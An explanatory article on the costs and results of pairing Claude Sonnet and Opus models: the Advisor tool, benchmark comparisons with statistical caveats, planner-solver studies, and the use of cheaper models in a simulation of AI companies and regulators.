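An expensive advisor can lower the total cost if its advice saves Sonnet enough steps. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, a consultation typically produces 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, including thinking, which cost about 4 cents at Opus 4.6's price. Reading the conversation can cost more. Without caching, Opus's input for a 50,000-token conversation costs 25 cents, so one consultation would cost about 29 cents in total, or 30% of a 96-cent bill.

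However, Sonnet used adaptive thinking when it worked alone, while Anthropic turned thinking off and added a special prompt when Sonnet had an advisor, so some or all of the saving could have come from turning thinking off. The 2.7-point gain is only about eight problems out of 300. If the two setups disagreed on a tenth of the problems, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, so luck could explain the gain. In February, Anthropic had reported a higher score, 75.9%, for Sonnet alone in a different setup.

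Anthropic's results on BrowseComp and Terminal-Bench 2.0 are better evidence because thinking was off in every run. On both tests, adding the advisor raised Sonnet's score and lowered its cost per task. The Terminal-Bench runs with an advisor also didn't use the special prompt, so that comparison is the best controlled of the three.

Anthropic recommends the advisor for long tasks with mostly mechanical steps, where a good plan matters. It is less useful for single questions, or when every step needs the stronger model. The benefit also shrinks as the two models get closer in ability, so it offered little on work where Sonnet 4.6 already matched Opus 4.6. In tests where the working model normally first called the advisor on its seventh turn or later, performance was 3 to 4 points lower when it was reminded to do so on its second turn.

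The reverse arrangement, with Opus planning and a smaller model doing the work, can perform badly. In *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026) tested 81 planner-solver pairs on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Opus 4.6 was the worst planner. It often answered from memory instead of passing the question to the solver, which had the search tools. Accuracy was 31.7% with Opus in both roles and 74.3% with the small model Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as solver.

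A planner that ignores its solver may only need clearer instructions, so this result doesn't show that Opus was bad at planning in general. But *DCAS* (2026) found a milder version of the same problem with the previous generation. Sonnet 4.5 scored 57.8% as a planner for a much smaller model, while Opus 4.5 scored 54.2% to 56.0%. One proposed explanation is that Sonnet wrote more explicit, step-by-step plans, which the smaller model could follow more easily. In both studies, the stronger model was the worse planner, so a company has to test the pair it intends to use.

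Researchers can also use Sonnet for most runs and Opus to check the conclusions. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a simulation where language models play AI companies, their funders and a regulator. They studied how keeping benchmark questions private affects the gap between a model's scores and its users' satisfaction. Because Sonnet 4.6 was cheaper, they ran it ten times under each of five conditions, and ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 three times each.

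The main pattern held with all three models. Private questions narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on the benchmarks where scores overstated satisfaction the most. Simulated companies spent 20% to 24% of their budgets on safety when Opus made the decisions and 26% to 30% when Sonnet did, a difference that more Sonnet runs would not have shown.

Sonnet was also faster, averaging 63 minutes per run compared with 79 for Opus. The financial saving was small. Dave and colleagues put the cost of a Sonnet run at $1 to $2, so the 50 main runs cost $50 to $100. At the same token use, those runs would have cost about $33 to $67 more with Opus.
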